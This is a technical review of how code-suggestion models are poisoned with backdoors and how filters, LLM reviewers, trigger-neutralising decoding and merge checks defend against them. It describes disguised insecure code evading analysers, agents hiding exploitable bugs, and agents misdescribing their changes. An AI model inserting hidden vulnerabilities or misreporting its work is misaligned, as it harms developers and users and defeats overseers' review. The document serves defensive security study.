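Output filters are more useful than training-data scans against Covert and TrojanPuzzle, because these attacks only work if the model's suggestion contains the insecure code in full. Filters don't have this advantage against CodeBreaker, whose code is disguised in the suggestion as well as in the training data.

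More recent results for static analysers are much worse than Meta's. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep and Bandit, another analyser, on Python programs written by three language models. They compared the alarms with separate security checks: security tests for SecEvalPlus, real attacks for BaxBench, and a language model's judgement for RiskyPy. The table shows the results for working programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models. The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures.

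| Benchmark | Programs that were insecure | Insecure programs flagged | Safe programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 4.2% | about 2% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 32.4% | about 36% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 93.8% | about 86% |

The analysers missed almost every vulnerability on SecEvalPlus. On RiskyPy they flagged almost every program, and the judge rated 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs as safe across the three models. On BaxBench, the analysers' alarms did not help predict whether an attack would succeed. The most common alarm there was about a server accepting connections on every network interface, which the tasks require.

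The RiskyPy figure overstates the false alarms a developer would see, because its creators chose tasks whose solutions an analyser had already flagged. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap with Meta's 96%. Meta's researchers looked for insecure coding practices, while Lunghi and colleagues counted a program as insecure only if it failed a security test or someone could exploit it. For example, using an outdated function can be bad practice even if an attacker can't exploit it.

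### An illustrative example: alarms in one working day

This example uses invented numbers for the developer and Meta's published figures for the filter. Suppose a developer sees 200 suggestions a day, of which four (2%) are insecure and 196 are secure.

With a recall of 79%, the filter catches 3.2 of the four insecure suggestions on an average day and misses 0.8. The number of false alarms depends on the false positive rate, which Meta's researchers did not publish. If 30% of the code they labelled was insecure, a precision of 96% implies a false positive rate of about 1.4%. The filter would then wrongly flag 2.8 secure suggestions a day, and just over half of the developer's roughly six daily alarms would be right. At a false positive rate of 10%, there would be about 20 false alarms a day, and only one alarm in seven would be right.

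Six withheld suggestions out of 200 would cost the developer very little. Six warnings might be tolerable, but 23 probably would not.

Suppose the company has 1,000 such developers, who receive 200,000 suggestions a day from a poisoned model. If one suggestion in 10,000 involves the poisoned task, and the model writes the target code in 40% of those cases, it makes eight poisoned suggestions a day. A filter that recognises the target code stops all eight, but it raises about 5,900 alarms in total, so nobody would notice the poisoning from the number of alarms. The company would have a better chance of noticing it if it kept the flagged code, grouped it by structure, and looked for patterns that an earlier model did not produce.

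DeepDevVuln's results in the VS Code extension show how hard it is to interpret alarms in real use. It flagged about 1% of the 6.7 million snippets, or about 67,000, while catching up to 90% of the flaws that CodeQL found. CodeQL confirmed at most about 1,160 of these alarms, or 1.7%, but it misses so many flaws in code fragments that many of the other alarms could also have been right.

### Asking the model to try again

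Instead of discarding flagged code, a filter can have the model rewrite it. Lunghi and colleagues tested a method called Steering, which runs Semgrep after each line that the model completes:

1. If Semgrep raises an alarm, delete the flagged line and everything after it.
2. Add the alarm and a recommended fix to the prompt, with an instruction to ignore the fix if it conflicts with the task.
3. Let the model continue from that point. If the same alarm comes back, start the whole program again.
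4. Stop after five attempts.

On RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. Many more programs were secure, but the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. When the model instead criticised and revised its own code without an analyser, 63.5% of programs were both working and secure, but this took about 18 times as much output as ordinary generation, compared with 1.7 times for Steering. No method significantly improved the two other models, both from the older Qwen2.5 family.

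Steering made results worse on BaxBench. In 79 of 83 cases, the models responded to the alarm about network connections by removing a setting that the task required, which made the applications unreachable. For DeepSeek, the share of working and secure applications fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

Steering is also too slow for suggestions that appear as someone types. With DeepSeek, it took 3.4 to 9.6 times as long as ordinary generation, which took 1.2 to 3.0 seconds per program. Steering would be more practical for a software agent, which already works for minutes at a time.

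A company should not use the same analyser both to guide the model and to measure the improvement. On RiskyPy, the methods guided by an analyser significantly increased the share of working programs without alarms in all 12 comparisons, but the separate judge found a significant security gain in only two.

Poisoned models could make this problem worse, but Lunghi and colleagues did not test them. If a model has learned both a plain and a disguised version of the target code, repeated attempts favour the disguised one because it is not flagged. Asking a different model to write the replacement would reduce this risk.

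### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review code without a rule for each pattern. In 2024 this offered little protection against CodeBreaker, whose disguised code also evaded GPT-4. In their work on CodeScan, Yan and colleagues tested whether newer models do better. For each of 15 weaknesses, they used GPT-4 to create ten samples disguised to evade static analysers and ten disguised further to evade GPT-4, 300 samples in total.

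Each reviewing model received two kinds of prompt. The open prompt asked it to report up to three weaknesses in the code. The specific prompt named the weakness and asked whether the code contained it. The table shows the share of samples that each model caught.

| Reviewer | Disguised against analysers, open prompt | Disguised against analysers, specific prompt | Disguised against GPT-4, open prompt | Disguised against GPT-4, specific prompt |
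|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.00% | 67.33% | 12.00% | 22.67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.67% | 100.00% | 94.67% | 98.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.33% | 99.33% | 88.67% | 100.00% |

The disguises of 2024 therefore no longer hide much from a current model. With the open prompt, GPT-5 mini leads GPT-5.4 by at most nine samples out of 150, which could be chance. The defender does not know which weakness the attacker chose, so an ordinary filter would need either something like the open prompt or a separate question for each weakness. Every extra question takes time and adds another chance of a false alarm.

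Every sample in this benchmark was vulnerable, so the results do not show how often the reviewers would flag secure code. A model that always answered yes to the specific prompt would score 100%. False alarms are a real risk when the code is only a fragment. In the 2023 study of code in the editor, OpenAI's Codex, prompted without examples, caught 98 of 100 vulnerable snippets but also flagged about 790 of 906 clean ones. It tended to report a vulnerability when relevant code was missing from the snippet. For example, it reported a possible buffer overflow because the snippet did not show where the program had reserved the memory.

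Newer reviewers are probably much better, but there is little direct evidence. Lunghi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the security judge for RiskyPy and compared it with two experienced software engineers on 50 programs. The engineers agreed on 33 of the programs, and the judge agreed with them on 28 of those. The paper does not report how many of the five disagreements were false alarms.

The two engineers disagreed on a third of the programs. One considered 30 secure and the other 17, so a filter's false alarm rate depends partly on whose judgement counts as correct.

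The CodeScan experiments are more encouraging. GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged only three of the 27 clean models (11%) when it examined their output directly, and each scan involved many checks, so its error rate per check must have been far lower. But GPT-5 mini was checking for one named weakness in a pattern shared by 20 suggestions. A filter has to judge each suggestion on its own, so a single odd line is more likely to mislead it.

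Price is no longer a serious obstacle to checking each suggestion. In the CodeScan tests, checking a short piece of code with GPT-5 mini cost about $0.0001, so checking 200 suggestions a day would cost about two cents per developer, though including the surrounding file would cost more. The delay matters more, because the reviewing model has to process the code and generate an answer before the suggestion can appear.

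A company could save time by having a static analyser check everything and a language model review only the alarms. *ZeroFalse* (2025) describes such a system and reports that reasoning models and prompts tailored to each weakness greatly improve precision without losing recall. This reduces false alarms but misses disguised code, because the analyser raises no alarm for the language model to review. To catch CodeBreaker, the language model has to review every suggestion in a sensitive context, whether or not the analyser flags it.

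Attackers can also use newer models. Yan and colleagues used GPT-5 to create a disguise that GPT-5 did not detect. So a reviewer's score on old disguises is a poor guide to how well it will detect code that an attacker has already tested on it.

### Comparing two versions of the prompt

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works while the model is writing and does not need to recognise insecure code. The method is designed for Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and relies on the observation that attackers usually put triggers in words that do not affect what the circuit should do. In a request for "a security 8-bit synchronous counter", for example, the trigger could be "security", which can be removed without changing the counter requested.

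For each request, the method works like this:

1. A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters extracts the functional requirements and drops everything else, such as style preferences and requests for quality.
2. At each token, the code model calculates raw scores for every possible next token twice, once from the full request and once from the extracted requirements.
3. The method measures the distance between the two sets of scores: D = √[(1/V) Σᵢ (fᵢ − rᵢ)²]. Here fᵢ is the score of token i with the full request, rᵢ is its score with the extracted requirements, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
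4. It blends them: final score = rᵢ + e^(−βD) × (fᵢ − rᵢ). The model chooses the next token from these final scores.

The setting β controls how strongly the method responds to a difference between the two sets of scores, and Yang and colleagues use 1.5. If the scores are close (D = 0.1), the full request keeps 86% of its extra influence. If a trigger pushes them apart (D = 2), the request keeps only 5%. Ordinary style requests therefore still have an effect, while a strong trigger loses most of its influence.

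Yang and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on the attack. If a trigger shifts the scores by an amount s and D is about equal to s, the shift that survives is s·e^(−βs), which is never more than 1/(βe). When β is 1.5, this maximum is about 0.25, which multiplies the odds of a token by 1.28. The limit applies only to triggers that shift many scores at once, because D averages over the whole vocabulary. If a trigger raised the score of only one token in 32,000 by 10 points, D would be just 0.06, and about 9.2 of the 10 points would survive.

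The experiments suggest that real triggers do this. Yang and colleagues poisoned three models with about 7 billion parameters, at a 5% poisoning rate. The backdoor added a hidden register that copied the circuit's input, which could leak data without affecting ordinary tests. The three triggers were a rare word, a sentence asking for correct code, and the word "security". On the 156 tasks of the VerilogEval benchmark, the method reduced average attack success from 89% to 2.2%. On a second benchmark, ResBench, average attack success fell from 93% to 1.4% in one table and 2.6% in another.

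Rewriting the request with GPT-5 was less reliable. On VerilogEval, the attack with the "security" trigger still succeeded about half the time, because GPT-5 often replaced the word with "secure" or "safe", which also set off the backdoor.

The method did not seem to reduce the quality of the code. On VerilogEval, the defended models solved between 42.5% and 44.7% of tasks, compared with 35.3% to 42.3% for models trained on clean data. The largest gain, 8.9 percentage points for CodeLlama, is doubtful because some of that model's percentages do not correspond to a whole number of the 156 tasks, so the results may leave out some tasks.

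The extraction step takes 50 to 200 milliseconds on a high-end consumer graphics card. The model must then process each token twice, though an optimised version generates 512 tokens in about 1.5 seconds. Running the method also requires the model's scores for every token, so a customer of a rented model would usually have to rely on the provider to run it.

Yang and colleagues discuss attackers who hide the trigger in a functional requirement, such as an extra output for debugging, but do not test this attack. The extractor would probably keep such a trigger. The researchers also tried a stricter version of the defence that ignores the written request and uses only the circuit's name, inputs and outputs. This stopped every attack, but the share of tasks solved fell from 45.9% to 17.1%.

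Applying the method to code would be harder. Developers often ask for code by starting to write it, so the trigger could be a comment, an import line or a formatting style instead of a word in a request. A simple adaptation would be to remove comments, reformat the code in a standard style, and compare the model's scores before and after. This might work well against the formatting backdoor in *Poison with Style*, which resisted most of the repairs. It would be less effective against a trigger in an import line, because the program needs that line.

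Removing words that do not affect function also causes a problem in software, where an instruction to validate all input may make no difference to ordinary tests but a lot of difference to security. The Verilog extractor removes security adjectives along with other descriptions of quality, but a software version would have to keep the security adjectives. The method also cannot help against triggerless poisoning, because both versions of the prompt contain the coding task, so the two sets of scores agree.

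### Poison that is not insecure

Aghakhani and colleagues' objection to scanning finished code also applies to filtering suggestions. If a cloud company has poisoned a model to favour its own libraries, each suggestion may be correct and secure, so a filter that looks for flaws may miss the poisoning.

A filter can deal with part of the problem by enforcing rules that are not about vulnerabilities. A company could have it block any library not on an approved list, but this would not stop the model from favoring one approved library over another. The filter could also compare web addresses and package names with lists of known malicious ones. That might have caught the script that sent a user's cryptocurrency key to a fraudulent website, if the site's address was already on a list.

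If poisoning makes a model favor one of two acceptable libraries, no single suggestion is wrong, so the company has to check how often the model recommends each library across many suggestions. If a trusted model recommends a library 20% of the time and the suspect model does so 40% of the time, about 80 relevant suggestions from each would usually be enough to detect the difference. The difference would not prove poisoning, because one model may have newer training data in which the library is more popular. If the bias has a trigger, it would appear only in suggestions for prompts that contain the trigger.

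Semantic Consensus Decoding could help in that last case because it responds to the trigger's effect on the scores, regardless of what code the attacker wants the model to suggest. If the bias has no trigger, the company has to rely on counting or on defences that limit what the model learns from a few files.

Given this objection, an output filter cannot be a complete defence against poisoning. But it is just as useful against insecure code, which nearly all the attacks that researchers have tested aim to produce.

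### What vendors run on suggestions

GitHub announced a security filter for Copilot in February 2023. According to the announcement, as quoted on the website of Devin, a rival AI coding agent, the filter used language models and "blocks insecure coding patterns in real-time". It targeted common flaws such as passwords written into the code, SQL injection and path injection. The quoted passage gives no error rates, and Copilot may use a different filter now.

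On its page for people who report security bugs, GitHub says that Copilot "doesn't test the code it suggests". This need not contradict the announcement, since a filter can look for known patterns without running the code. Developers should still not assume that a suggestion has passed a security test. GitHub also excludes Copilot's suggestions from its bug bounty programme.

Copilot also has a duplicate detection filter, which developers could mistake for a security check. Microsoft says it helps prevent suggestions that closely match public code. It might occasionally block a suggestion that repeats a poisoned public file, but a poisoned model normally adapts the target code to the developer's own program, so there may be no close match.

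Little evidence shows how much such filters improve developers' final code. The paper on DeepDevVuln reports that the model reduced the rate of vulnerabilities in developers' JavaScript by 89.64%. That figure is almost the same as the model's recall against CodeQL's findings, so it was probably calculated on the assumption that developers fix everything the model correctly flags. Neither this result nor Meta's figures for the Insecure Code Detector come from poisoned models.

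GitHub also scans code later, when a developer proposes to merge it into a project.

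## Whether developers and merge checks catch insecure suggestions

If an insecure suggestion passes the filter, the developer who reads it or the checks that run before new code is merged into a project can still catch it. In experiments, developers missed most of the insecure code an assistant gave them. Merge checks analyze much more of the program than a filter does, but insecure suggestions from a poisoned model can get past them too.

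### Developers working with a poisoned assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) tested whether professional developers notice poisoned suggestions. The researchers recruited 30 developers, 12 of whom worked in security, from three companies and divided them into three groups of ten. One group had a completion tool, which suggests the next piece of code as the developer types. Another had a generation tool, which writes a snippet from a description in English. The third had no AI tool. The researchers did not tell participants that the tools were poisoned.

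Both tools used a CodeGen model with about 6 billion parameters, which the researchers had poisoned with TrojanPuzzle. The triggers were terms developers would naturally use for the tasks, such as "sql query".

The participants had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database, and look up a website's IP address. The tools suggested a fixed encryption key and the insecure ECB mode for the first task, code open to SQL injection for the second, and code open to operating-system command injection for the third. The table shows how many developers in each group submitted each flaw, with the number who got it from the tool in brackets. One developer without a tool did not finish the encryption task.

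| Flaw | No tool | Completion tool | Generation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure encryption key | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 (4) | 10 of 10 (9) |
| ECB mode | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 (3) | 8 of 10 (8) |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 (9) |
| Command injection | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 (3) | 7 of 10 (7) |

Developers with the generation tool accepted the poisoned code in 33 of 40 cases, compared with 13 of 40 for the completion tool. The poison did not change the number of SQL flaws, because nearly everyone wrote an unsafe query even without help. Its effect on the encryption mode was much clearer, with a gap of eight of ten against one of nine that is unlikely to be chance. But no group had a clean assistant, so the study cannot separate the effect of the poison from the effect of using an assistant.

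The completion tool did less harm mainly because developers who used it searched the web for example code first. Many pasted the code they found, so the tool had no chance to suggest any. Developers who hand a whole task to an agent don't have this accidental protection.

Most users of the generation tool skimmed the code and checked only that it worked. Security experts did no better overall, and none of the eight who had a tool used a secure key. One of them had already chosen a secure encryption mode, then accepted ECB, an insecure mode, from the tool while fixing an unrelated error. He said he was too rushed to think about security. Developers might take more care with their own company's code, but they have deadlines there too.

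The researchers had earlier surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students. About 51% said they often or always trusted completion tools, but only 12% said this of generation tools. In the laboratory, however, generation tools led to far more insecure code than completion tools. This may be because most people who distrusted the tools worried that the code would not work, and only three mentioned security.

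Oh and colleagues conclude that developers should review suggestions for security as well as function, and that companies need code analysis, manual security inspections and specialised training. They also suggest asking the tool for more secure code, as one participant did. This advice is doubtful if the model is poisoned, because that participant still submitted the fixed key and ECB mode, and general security instructions made almost no difference to the poisoned model in *Poison with Style*.

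### Developers working with ordinary assistants

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared 33 people given an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex with 14 who worked without one. Most were students. People with the assistant wrote secure solutions less often on four of five tasks. On the encryption task, 21% of them wrote a secure solution, compared with 43% of the others. Yet on every task, people with the assistant were, on average, more confident that their code was secure.

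The evidence for harm is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. When the researchers combined all five tasks and controlled for experience, the effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

Later studies found little or no harm. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 freelance and other developers build part of a website with no AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini, or with the paid version. They gave each working solution one point for each of five common flaws it avoided. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid version, but the differences were not statistically significant. Gemini seemed to help most with storing passwords safely. More than 90% of the solutions in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, in which another website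 makes a user's browser send a request the user did not intend.

Jost and colleagues also describe two smaller studies. In one, with 58 students, an assistant increased security bugs by no more than 10%. In the other, with 25 students and professionals, Copilot users wrote more secure code on the harder task, but Copilot had no effect on the easier one.

These results do not show that developers catch an assistant's mistakes, because finished code can look the same whether the suggestion was good or the developer corrected a bad one. Assistants have also improved since 2022. The comparison makes assistants look better partly because people write so much insecure code on their own.

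*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined whether developers recognise insecure code. In the study, 44 professionals each did one Java task with Copilot and another without it, and were told that security would count. Copilot doubled the number of working solutions to the harder task, from 10 of 22 to 20 of 22, but no solution to either task was fully secure. Developers said their own solution was insecure in only 11 of 88 cases.

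Developers also rarely ask AI assistants for secure code. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professionals and watched them code with an AI assistant. None mentioned security requirements in their first prompt, even those who had just discussed the relevant flaws in the interview. The researchers conclude that AI assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it, so a poor review matters more than it used to.

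### When an agent writes the whole feature

In the study of poisoned tools, developers missed flaws in snippets of a few lines. An agent can change dozens of files at once, and the unsafe call might be one line among hundreds. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 agent users in August and September 2026. Of these users, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with it, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

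Someone who reads only the agent's summary has almost no chance of noticing the poison. In the Flask example, "added a profile page that shows the user's name" describes the safe and unsafe versions equally well. Summaries can also be wrong. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) cites research on mismatches between agents' descriptions and their code, where the most common problem was that the agent described a change it had not made.

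Code review also misses harm that an agent does while working. The backdoor described earlier, which sent a password file to an attacker, may leave no trace in the finished program. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of those who reviewed code carefully often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as running commands or using the internet, without looking closely.

Evidence from project records on how often people review agents' work is less consistent. On GitHub, a developer or agent proposes changes in a pull request, which others can review before the project merges it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. A person took part in reviewing 16%.

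The 61% figure is easy to misread. About two thirds of these pull requests came from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). The developer may have checked the code before opening the pull request, and many of the projects may review little of anyone's work. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, the counts published by Duma and colleagues imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the others. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% of those on people's work.

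*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap by separating two kinds of AI-written pull request and counting ordinary comments as well as reviews. When a person submitted work done with an agent, 79% of the merged pull requests had no review or comment from anyone else, compared with 20% for work done without AI and 2% for work the agent submitted from its own account. People with no earlier code in the project got the least scrutiny for AI-assisted work, although they are probably the least able to spot a mistake in it. The researchers suggest that these changes may have been simple, but they did not check.

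Labelling code as AI-written may not make reviewers more thorough. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code. Participants looked at code for longer when it had an AI label, by up to 60% for complex code, but they did not scan it in more detail. The study did not measure whether participants found more faults.

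A project can use GitHub's CODEOWNERS feature to name the people responsible for its most sensitive files, and GitHub then automatically asks them to review changes to those files. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (2025) reports that code owners did more reviewing after a project named them, but still took part in only a moderate share of the relevant pull requests.

### What merge checks can see

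Merge checks can examine the whole project and run for minutes instead of milliseconds, so they can do four kinds of analysis that a filter cannot do well on a fragment of code.

**Whole-project analysis** follows data between files. Suppose one file reads a document name from a web request and passes it to a function in another file, which opens the document. A filter that scans only the second file cannot determine whether the name came from an outsider. An analyser such as CodeQL marks the request as untrusted, follows the name through each function call, and reports a warning if the name reaches the file system without a check.

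Static analysis at the merge should work well against poison that produces recognisable insecure code. *Poison with Style* reports that its attack withstood static analysis of the model's output. But the researchers had used CodeQL to select the vulnerable training code, so a CodeQL scan at the merge would probably catch much of what the model learned to write. A scan still fails if the analyser can't detect the dangerous call, and CodeQL missed most of the code that CodeBreaker had disguised.

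**Dependency checks** compare a project's outside libraries with lists of known vulnerable or malicious libraries. They can reveal a library that an agent added without being asked, which helps against poison that promotes an attacker's package. They would not detect the Flask attack, because Flask already installs the library that contains the unsafe call.

Security tests, like those used before a model's release, attack the running program, so they can catch disguised code too. But if the same agent writes the code and the tests, it may leave out the test that would expose the flaw.

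**AI security review** can trace how a change affects the rest of the project. *CyberDual* (2026) tested it against AI agents that hid exploitable bugs in ordinary maintenance work. The reviewers were Claude Code, with Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and Codex, with GPT-6 Sol. The researchers ran a working exploit before and after each review to check whether the bug remained. The reviewers often missed bugs that imitated an official fix or were hidden in real maintenance history, and the projects' own tests did not help. These agents designed each bug to fit its surroundings, whereas a poisoned model repeats a learned pattern, which may be easier to spot.

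A merge check only helps if the project runs it and acts on the result. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes a Semgrep scan of 675 security-related pull requests written by AI agents. Among those written by Cursor, the scan flagged problems in 11.1% of the accepted pull requests and 20.0% of the rejected ones. Some of these may have been false positives, but the results suggest that even work meant to improve security can add new flaws.

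### When the reviewer shares the writer's fault

Many teams could end up using the same model to write and review code. If that model is poisoned, the training that made it likely to write an unsafe call may also make it less likely to flag that call in review. During review, the model also reads the developer's code, including any trigger in it, such as a comment or formatting style.

Using another company's model as the reviewer does not fully solve this problem, because if both companies trained on the same public files, both models may have learned from the same poisoned files. The finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes suggests that a larger reviewer would not necessarily be safer.

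A model can be much better at reviewing code than at writing it. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 pieces of their own code that a formal verification tool had proved vulnerable. When asked to look for security flaws, the models recognised 70 of the 89 (79%). Mousavi and colleagues asked Copilot to review and improve the code from their participants' sessions. It fixed 13 of 14 cases in which the code could use an outdated security protocol, but only 42% of the cases in which the program failed to check that it had reached the right server. It did not mention several of the flaws in the harder task.

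These models were not deliberately poisoned, so the results are only indirect evidence. A model trained on poisoned files to write an unsafe call might still identify the flaw when asked. But an attacker who controls the whole model could also train it to approve the call.

Researchers could use existing poisoned models to test whether poisoning also affects how a model reviews code. They would show each model the insecure code it was poisoned to suggest and the safe version, with and without the trigger, and ask whether each version is secure. They would then ask a clean copy of the model the same questions. If only the poisoned model approved the insecure code, the poison would have affected its reviewing.

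Shared faults also reduce the value of a second review. If two reviewers each miss 21% of flaws and their mistakes are independent, both will miss about 4.4%. If they miss the same flaws, the second review adds nothing. A team should choose a reviewer with different training data where it can. It should also remove comments and reformat the code before at least one review, to remove some triggers. CodeQL and security tests help because they do not learn from the poisoned files.
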